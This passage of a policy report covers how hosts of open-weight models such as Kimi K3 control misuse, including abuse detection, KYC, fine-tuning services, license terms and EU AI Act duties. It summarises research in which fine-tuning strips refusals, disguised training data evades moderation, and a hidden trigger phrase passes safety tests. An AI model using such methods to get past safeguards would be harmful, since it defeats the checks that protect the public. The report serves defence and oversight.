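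| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | DeepInfra | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | AWS account | Azure account | Account and key | Account and key |
| What abuse detection can use | Live requests, plus stored text unless the customer opts out | Live requests; stored text depends on Fireworks | Live requests only | Live requests only, for customers with zero retention |
| Retention of text | Up to 30 days for abuse detection | Fireworks' rules apply | None | None for customers with zero retention |
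| Zero data retention | A setting, if the model allows it | Depends on Fireworks | Standard | Available |
| Content filter on by default | No; Guardrails is an optional extra | Yes, according to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation | None advertised | Optional |

AWS lists only Anthropic's two Claude Fable models as requiring human review, so a Bedrock customer can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 without agreeing to such review. Moonshot could ask for the same condition because, according to 吕, AWS shares revenue from Kimi with it. But a developer that earns money from every request has little reason to ask for checks that might drive customers away.

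Microsoft adds a filter but promises less about the data than it does for its own services. It warns in its catalog entry that Foundry's commitments on where data stays do not apply to K3, and it leaves customers to judge whether they can share data with Fireworks.

DeepInfra advertises zero retention. In its guide for companies facing a security review, it cites its independent security certifications and US data centers but doesn't describe any abuse detection of its own. It could still filter live requests and count alerts, but it presumably couldn't tell the police what a customer had typed a week earlier.

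Together AI's *Model Library* offers Kimi on shared servers, as reserved capacity and on dedicated machines. Customers usually sign a contract for reserved or dedicated capacity, so the host has a natural opportunity to ask who they are and what they plan to do. Customers of the shared service normally need only an account and an API key.

None of the four services clearly offers all three things an investigator would want: customer verification, a default filter and a short-lived log. A customer planning misuse would probably choose a service with zero retention and no filter, and would pay very little extra for it because K3's price is similar everywhere.

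### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A customer who wants no filter can rent machines and load Kimi on them. Google Cloud, for instance, supports K3 both through ready-made templates and on clusters that the customer manages in more detail. Google presumably knows which model a customer chose from a template, but it may see only that many processors are busy if the customer brings its own files and software.

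Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who develop advanced AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument and proposes that these companies act as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators by securing models and data, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers report, and cutting off those who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments by checking passengers, and banks do so by reporting suspicious payments.

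The argument is attractive because frontier AI needs so much hardware that a regulator would have to supervise only a few large companies. These companies already collect billing records and basic data on how customers use their machines. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably use this information to tell training from inference and to estimate how much computing power a job has used, without reading the customer's data. The information isn't enough to determine what the model is doing. The US government started to require identification of foreign cloud customers under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

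The argument is weaker for misuse of a hosted model. Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with very large jobs, such as training a frontier model, and their definition of a compute provider excluded services that sell access to ready-made models. They thought the same powers could still help if governments wanted to regulate such services. Ansari applies the argument to inference but notes that a training run belongs to one identifiable customer and can last for months, while an inference service receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

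Kimi K3's size restores some of the infrastructure provider's advantage. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* reports that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, which would cost about $184,000 a month at an illustrative $4 per accelerator per hour. Few customers rent that much, so a cloud company could feasibly identify them. Knowing who they are would not reveal what they type, however, and a smaller, cheaper setup might be enough for a patient attacker. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers could also move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

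#### What inference services can observe

Ansari's survey is the most detailed assessment of which controls on inference are feasible. Ansari rates 20 controls, from counting tokens to cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and finds that 15 already exist in some form as commercial products. These 15 include request tracing, output filters, rate limits and customer suspension. Proofs and certificates for individual answers need years more research, and no vendor measures the energy use of single requests for oversight purposes.

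An existing product may not stop a capable attacker, so Ansari also rated each control against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 controls were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, since most of the controls depend on an honest host.

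These ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 controls for readiness and gave the same rating for five. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, three of which mainly sell their own closed-weight models. A small host that competes on price may lack a control that Google offers, so the survey is a better guide to what DeepInfra or Together AI could build than to what they have.

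Kimi K3 routes each token to a few of its experts, and Ansari suggests that a log of this routing could show what kind of work a customer is doing, such as writing code or recalling facts. This is one of the less developed ideas, and no vendor in the survey offers it. It suits open-weight hosts particularly well, though, because a host that runs K3 controls the serving software and could record the routing itself without storing any text. The categories are probably too broad to identify misuse directly, because malware and ordinary software would both look like code. The log might still show that a customer who signed up to run a chatbot for insurance clerks was writing programs instead.

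## Fine-tuning services and the models they produce

Together AI offers to fine-tune Kimi K3 on a customer's examples. A company might use this service to make the model answer in the style of its support staff or recognize its product codes. Fine-tuning produces a new model, which may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original even if the customer did not intend that. The host can then infer little about the model it is about to serve from the tests it used to approve the original.

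### Full fine-tuning and adapters

A training example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The service measures how likely the model is to produce that answer, adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of examples.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new model as large as the original. A method that needs fewer resources freezes the original weights and trains an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, might learn two narrow grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized grid of changes, which the server adds to the original. The adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million, or 0.8%. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) put the usual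 range at 0.1% to 1%.

Either method can weaken refusals, probably because customers' examples nearly always show the model doing what the user asks. Researchers disagree about whether the model loses its ability to distinguish harmful requests or keeps that ability but answers them anyway.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 fine-tuned models. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to classify requests as harmful or harmless, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had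 weakened. The models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction had less influence on how they began their answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output. Other researchers attribute the weakened refusals to a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings.

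This finding means a host can run the original model's probe on the fine-tuned copy as an extra filter. The probe classified at least 97.7% of test requests correctly in every model. That accuracy is too low for the probe to be the only filter on millions of requests a day, and the probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources.

### How much harmless data weakens refusals

The finding that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, even on harmless data, goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then sent them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, a harmless public dataset of instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose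 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned models give a much better idea of how often training on harmless data makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They started from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 had weakened, meaning that their rate of compliance with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's. The table covers the 105 adapters they trained on seven of the original models, using 1,600 examples for each adapter.

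| Training data | Adapters that weakened refusals | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming requests) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | A few points, except in one model |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points |

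Full fine-tuning raised harmful compliance more than adapters did. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the three instruction collections raised it from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with adapters, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning. Harmful compliance rose less in the one mixture-of-experts model, reaching 11% to 22% after training on the same collections. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model but is about 90 times as large, so this result is only weak evidence about Kimi.

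Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run with the same model and data but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points and once by 26. A host that tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that the next one made from the same model and data is safe.

Results from other people's fine-tuning recipes are no more reliable. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on the same data substantially damaged the same model's refusals. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the disagreement.

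### What a well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, millions of dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI's own best training methods. Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

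The biology version improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser well. It still scored below OpenAI's closed-weight o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, on which it led by one point. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

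OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, partly because other open-weight models were nearly as capable. The comparison was cautious, since the team gave gpt-oss harmful training but did not give the rival models the same training. But it offers little reassurance about models released since. GLM-5.2, for example, helped with all of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks without fine-tuning. The OpenAI team, Wallace and colleagues, also warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each one added only a little.

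### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Developers want to release models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most effective settings for each and discarding results in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that researchers had specially hardened. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, but early tests of two larger models found them no more resistant. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same kind of attack.

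They also applied seven hardening methods themselves. Four made almost no difference to the average result of malicious attacks. Two severely damaged Llama's general abilities and still left it easy to corrupt. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of three models and had no effect on the other two. Papers often report that such methods withstand thousands of training steps, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers usually break them within several hundred.

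Hardening did better against a weaker attack that used short training and only 2% harmful data. One method, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped another model much less. This is encouraging for fine-tuning services, because a host that screens data and limits training length may restrict attackers to roughly this weaker attack. But attackers who train on their own machines face no such limits.

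Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, as Moonshot did by cutting hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Casper and colleagues find mixed evidence that this works. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a tendency such as toxicity, but researchers don't know how well it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar model without that cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them expensive.

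### What a fine-tuning host can control

Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning require control over the process. A fine-tuning host has this control, which the developer of an open-weight model lacks.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility checks | Anonymous customers and known abusers | Front companies, stolen accounts and accidental damage by honest customers |
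| Screening of training data | Openly harmful examples | Attacks that look harmless; ordinary data that weakens refusals |
| Limits on some domains | Training on pathogens or attack code | Customers who only want the refusals gone |
| Safety tests before and after | Most accidental damage and crude attacks | Hidden triggers; harms that the test doesn't cover |
| Refusing to serve a failed model | Misuse through the host's own service | Copies that the customer can take away |
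| Restricting export | Use of the new model beyond the host's filters | Customers who train their own copy elsewhere |
| Record of parentage | Which models came from a faulty original or dataset | Changes made after a model leaves the host |

A fine-tuning service can check its customers more strictly than an ordinary inference service can, because it has fewer customers and each job takes longer. Price alone won't keep attackers out, since the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost only twenty cents.

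How well data screening works depends heavily on the tool. Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools, which flagged 17%, 4% and 6% of 100 harmful training prompts. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when it saw prompts and answers together. But nothing they tried, including GPT-4, flagged a set of ten examples with no openly harmful content, and training on those examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo give the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of harmful requests. Screening also requires the host to inspect data that customers may consider confidential, although the inspection can be fully automatic.

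Hosts can add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that preserves the internal patterns behind refusals. It kept more of them than ordinary adapter training did, with little loss in mathematics scores, but the evidence comes from fairly small models.

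Limiting the domains of fine-tuning data seems less useful than it sounds. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from better browsing, so a host that rejected biology data but ignored the loss of refusals might have missed most of the danger. Domain limits make more sense for data with an obvious harmful use, such as a collection of working exploits.

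Testing the finished model is probably the best control, because it measures the result regardless of the cause. The host also needs to test the original model, because a high rate of compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning might not be the customer's doing. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Their set of 288 requests is large enough to detect a rise of 10 percentage points fairly reliably. At DeepInfra's prices, generating answers of up to 128 tokens with K3.1 Pro would cost about 35 cents, or less than $20 if written reasoning made them 50 times longer. A host should be able to afford that for every fine-tune.

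A deliberate attacker can still pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. Adding a secret trigger phrase to the requests raised the rate to 63.3%. The host therefore still needs to filter prompts and answers after the model has passed.

If a fine-tuned model fails a test, the host can retrain it with more refusal examples, or serve it behind stricter filters if the customer's product has a narrow purpose. The host can also withhold the model entirely, but this only works if the customer doesn't already have the file, so hosts should test before they allow a download.

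An export ban keeps a fine-tuned model where the host can filter its answers and delete it, but it also prevents honest customers from taking the model to another supplier. Many of them choose open-weight models so that they can change suppliers. It might be reasonable to allow export only for models that pass testing.

A parentage record adds the training data's hash, the fine-tuning method and the new test results to the original model's approval record. The hash lets the host find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. The record should also include the amount of computing used for fine-tuning, which helps determine whether EU law treats whoever modified the model as a model's provider.

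Casper and colleagues list customer checks and monitoring of fine-tuning services among the available measures, but their list binds no host.

### Fine-tuning of closed-weight models

A closed-weight developer can apply the same controls, with the advantage that a customer whose fine-tune it rejects can't train the same model at another company. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues described in 2023, customers uploaded data, OpenAI trained the model, and customers could send prompts to the result but never received its weights. A customer whom Together AI rejects, by contrast, can download Kimi and try to fine-tune it elsewhere.

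Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the attacks. Qi and colleagues carried out theirs through OpenAI's own service, and as far as they knew, none of their data triggered its moderation. Hossain and colleagues cite later research in which attackers disguised harmful training data to get past such checks. But a developer that keeps the weights can respond afterward by deleting the fine-tuned model or improving its checks for everyone. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication so that it could respond.

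### How license terms reach hosts and customers

Some model licenses require a host to pass their rules on to its customers, who usually deal only with the host. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces a clause from the responsible AI licenses under which anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the restrictions on use as "an enforceable provision" in any agreement about its use. A fine-tuning service under such a license would have to put the restrictions in its customer contract, and a customer who published the fine-tuned model would have to include them in its own terms of use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that Google's Gemma license requires distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

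Cloud companies can have customers accept a model's license terms as part of sign-up. Microsoft's customers accept them when they use certain deployments in Foundry, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Some licenses also restrict the host's business. One of Mistral's, for example, bars companies from supplying a model commercially without a separate license.

Other licenses give the developer no control over use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, a common software license, does not allow restrictions on use because it grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions for redistribution. If a developer publishes a use policy alongside an Apache-licensed model, hosts can probably treat the policy as a request. In that study, 17.8% of the models had custom licenses with use policies.

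License terms have led to the removal of a derivative at least once. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Its staff knew which project the model was based on, so they were able to cite a license condition attached to that project.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

This is usually much harder to establish. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,142,823 model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025. It found 1,916 original models whose licenses restricted harmful uses, traced 133,812 models derived from them, and checked whether each derivative's page still showed such restrictions.

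The share of derivatives that still showed the restrictions fell by half every 1.31 steps, where a step is one fine-tune, merge, compression or similar change. At that rate, about a third still show them after two steps and a fifth after three. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was clear enough to determine which rules apply to a model. It was clear enough for 38% of models after one step, more than half at some points between the second and fourth steps, 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

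The loss at the first step probably matters more to hosts than the limit at seven steps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models with two or more rounds of changes. Most hosts will therefore deal with originals and their direct descendants, and for most direct descendants the record is already unclear.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) also found a license risk or conflicting label for 55.46% of the 908,449 related models it checked, mostly because of poor labeling. In one case, someone had relabeled a Llama 3 derivative as Apache 2.0. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traced licenses from models into applications, found that permissive licenses were kept 95.1% of the time and AI-specific licenses 4.2% of the time. The paper advises developers who need their rules followed to use contracts or control who can download the model.

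The restrictions may still be legally binding. Xu and colleagues measured only what the public can see, and they note that an obligation can continue after the label disappears. A host that loads a derivative marked Apache 2.0 might still be breaking the original model's license. The host should trace the derivative back to the original or, if it can't, ask the uploader to state which model it came from.

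Repositories could help if they enforce the right licensing rule. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that copies a parent model's license to unlabeled derivatives. It had no effect on their seven-step limit when Hugging Face enforced it for less than half of those models, because many families have no ancestor with a clear license. Requiring every uploader to declare a license, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better, extending the limit to about 20 steps on average at 75% enforcement. A license label would inform an honest host, but it would not restore refusals that fine-tuning may have removed.

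### Security and medical customers

Restrictions on fine-tuning can hinder legitimate work. A hospital may want a model that discusses overdoses frankly, and a security company may need one that writes working attack code to test its clients' systems.

This may be less of a problem for medical customers. None of the 21 adapters that Cao and colleagues trained on MedQA weakened refusals by 10 points or more, so a host that tests the finished model could accept most medical jobs without a special rule. But exam questions are a narrow kind of medical data, and a hospital's records of conversations with patients may have an effect closer to that of general instructions.

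The security company wants a model with the capabilities that the host's test is designed to detect. The usual solution is to give access only to vetted users. CFG, a European think tank, suggests that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. A fine-tuning host can already do something similar with a public model by verifying the company, keeping the fine-tuned model on the host's own servers and letting only the company's named employees use it. OpenAI's program for vetted security teams applies the same principle to closed-weight models. Independent researchers may struggle to qualify, even though they also find serious flaws.

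*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects more broadly that closing access to open-weight models moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. A security company or criminal that a host turns away can rent machines and train its own model without the host's tests or logs. This is easy with a small model that can run on a single processor but much harder with Kimi K3, so a host's refusal has more effect when the model is Kimi K3.

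An attacker may not need to train a model, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report. A host that refuses to train such a model should also refuse to load one that a customer brings from Hugging Face, so it needs to run the same safety test on imported models as on the ones it fine-tunes.

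## When European and Chinese law treat a host as the responsible party

Under the EU's AI Act, a host that sells answers from an unmodified copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro has far fewer duties than the model's developer. The Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. China's rules instead make whoever offers an AI service to the public responsible for it, even if another company trained the model.

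The AI Act regulates models separately from AI systems, which combine a model with other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that the rules for models bind only the provider, while the rules for systems also cover other parties, including deployers, which use a system under their own authority in their professional work. A host can therefore be the provider of a system while Moonshot remains the provider of the model inside it.

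The main source on these roles is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Summaries of the guidelines disagree, partly because some, such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a preliminary version with different thresholds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, probably a slip for 2025, but a host should still check for a newer version before relying on a threshold.

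| What the host does | Its role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to an unmodified model already on the EU market | Probably provider of a system, but not of the model | Mark AI-generated output; tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Changes a model significantly | Provider of the modified model | Document the change; manage risks if the model is among the most capable |
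| Builds a system on a model whose developer excluded the EU | Provider of both the model and the system | All the duties of a model's provider |
| Changes a system so that it becomes high-risk | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, logging and human oversight, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### Hosting a model without changing it

Putting a model on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission lists several ways to do this, including a download, a programming interface and a cloud service. When a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider rather than the repository. Moonshot had already published K3.1 Pro when DeepInfra began selling it, so DeepInfra is probably not the model's provider either. A self-hosting enterprise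 is in a similar position. The Commission gives the example of an employer that provides its staff with licenses for a model already on the EU market, and says the employer does not have to verify that the model complies with the Act.

However, the guidelines give no example of a company that downloads published weights and sells access to them. It is also unclear whether such a service is an AI system. If a programming interface is just another way to supply a model, DeepInfra is reselling Moonshot's model and has few duties under the Act. If the interface turns the model into a system, DeepInfra is that system's provider.

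In *European Union AI Act*, IONOS, a German cloud company that hosts open-weight models, takes the second view and considers itself the provider of an AI system for every model in its catalog, modified or not. It leaves the duties for the models themselves to their developers and does not verify the developers' documentation. This reading seems safer for managed inference services, which usually add filters and other software around the model. It fits infrastructure providers poorly because they only rent out machines and may not know which model a customer runs.

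Responsibility can be unclear when two companies share a service. Microsoft sells Kimi K3 through Foundry, while Fireworks runs it. The Act's definition depends on whose name is on the product, which points to Microsoft, but Fireworks controls the software that would have to mark the output. The two companies need to settle responsibility for the marking in their contract.

Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. IONOS now adds an invisible statistical watermark to most text as the model generates it, and customers cannot turn it off. IONOS warns that answers may differ slightly from those the same model gives elsewhere. A host that adds a watermark should therefore repeat its safety tests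 with the watermark on.

### Models whose developers exclude Europe

Some developers keep their models out of the EU. Tencent, for example, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea in its license for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video model. If a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and a host still builds the model into a system it offers there, the European Commission treats the host as the model's provider.

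Bringing an excluded model to Europe is the most burdensome way for a host to become a model's provider. A company that modifies a model has to document only its modification, but the guidelines set no such limit for a host in this position. The host would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen, and would probably be breaking the developer's license as well. Hosts should therefore check a license for excluded territories before adding a model to a European catalog.

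A partial exclusion is harder to judge. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gives no rights to companies based in the EU, but it lets people there use products that contain the model. Meta has probably not excluded the EU market as clearly as the Commission requires, so it may still count as the provider.

### The one-third test for modified models

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the EU AI Act does not settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

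As a rule of thumb, the Commission expects a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights for each token, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

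The model is therefore just above the systemic-risk threshold, and a modifier becomes a provider once the modification uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines give this formula for models that use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi, counting only the active weights makes sense, and the Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

| Modification | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of original training |
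|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each | 800,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 0.000002% |
| Large fine-tune | 1 billion | 3 × 10^20 | 0.0025% |
| Extended training on a new field | 100 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.25% |
| Reaching the threshold | 13.3 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 33% |

For full fine-tuning, the number of weights cancels out, so the test compares only the amounts of training data. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing per token, so it falls even further below the threshold. If a host doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

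The job in the first row is about the size of those Cao and colleagues used to weaken models' refusals. Their models were smaller than the hypothetical model here, but even if the hypothetical model needed a thousand times as much data, the job would use less than 0.01% of the threshold. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Merging two models by averaging their weights takes very little computing, but the Commission includes the computing used to train both models when it estimates the merged model's total. The guidelines don't make clear whether the same rule applies to the one-third test. If it does, a host could become a provider just by merging two models that took a lot of computing to train.

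It is also unclear who the modifier is when a customer uses a fine-tuning service. The guidelines suggest control over the weights may help decide between the original provider and a downstream company. By the same logic, a host that keeps the fine-tuned weights might be the modifier even though its customer chose the data. The question will rarely matter while almost no fine-tunes come near the threshold.

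### Whether removing refusals is a significant change

The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the Commission could decide that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines list systemic risk separately from capabilities, which suggests that a modification can be significant even if it doesn't make the model more capable. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety at scale. A capable model that helps anyone write attack code presents more of this risk than one that usually refuses.

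On the other hand, the Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and removing refusals mostly exposes capabilities the model already had. The European Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for removing a model's systemic-risk classification. A host could argue that removing safeguards is equally irrelevant to the classification, but this is not fully convincing, because a model can become much more dangerous while staying in the same category.

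The reason for the threshold may be a bigger obstacle. The Commission holds modifiers responsible because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. But any developer that publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. The Commission's *General FAQ* omits the broader test and treats modifiers as providers only when they use more than a third of the original compute.

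A host that accidentally weakens a model's refusals is therefore very unlikely to become its provider. The case for treating a host as the provider is stronger if it deliberately removes the refusals from one of the most capable models and sells the result to the public, but the Commission would still have to depart from its own rule of thumb.

### What a model's provider owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must normally also provide technical documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. A modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.

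Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on. A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold with such a model takes on these duties too. If a host stays below the threshold, the duties remain with the developer, which has no access to the host's servers.

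The NIS2 Directive, another EU law, partly fills this gap. Through member states' national laws, it requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage security risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Managed inference services probably count as cloud companies. But NIS2 deals with attacks on a service, so it does not require the host to stop a paying customer from generating phishing emails.

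#### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so most frontier-scale open-weight models probably do not qualify for it.

Many open-weight licenses would not qualify anyway. The European Commission requires that anyone be able to use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and it rejects licenses that demand a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. Moonshot's K3 license would probably fail this test because it requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The Commission does accept reasonable safety terms and verifying users before a download.

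The exemption also does little for a host that becomes a provider by modifying a model. If the host sells access and keeps the modified weights on its own servers, it has not released an open-source model, even if the original model was open-source.

#### The status of the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Signing it helps a provider demonstrate compliance but, unlike following the EU's harmonized technical standards, does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission may take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information.

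A developer's signature does not bind the hosts of its model. If Moonshot signed the Code, DeepInfra would still owe nothing under it. The Commission can make a code generally valid throughout the EU by a further legal act, but the current Code covers providers' duties, so even that would not bind most hosts.

### High-risk uses and deployers' logs

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when a company modifies an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose an insurer uses a Kimi chatbot to summarize claims and later adapts it to price individual health insurance policies, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but its host probably does not. The Act requires suppliers to such a provider to agree in writing on the information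 and technical access it needs, so the insurer can expect some help from its host.

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

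Many hosts keep conversation text for no more than 30 days, and some keep none, so a bank that uses such a service to decide on loans will have to store its own records. IONOS already tells its customers to log requests and replies themselves. The logs need to show how the system operated, but the Act does not explicitly require every prompt in full, so the bank may be able to delete some sensitive text earlier. No general six-month rule applies to ordinary chatbots.

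### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

One part of the Act comes closer to requiring hosts to prevent misuse. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

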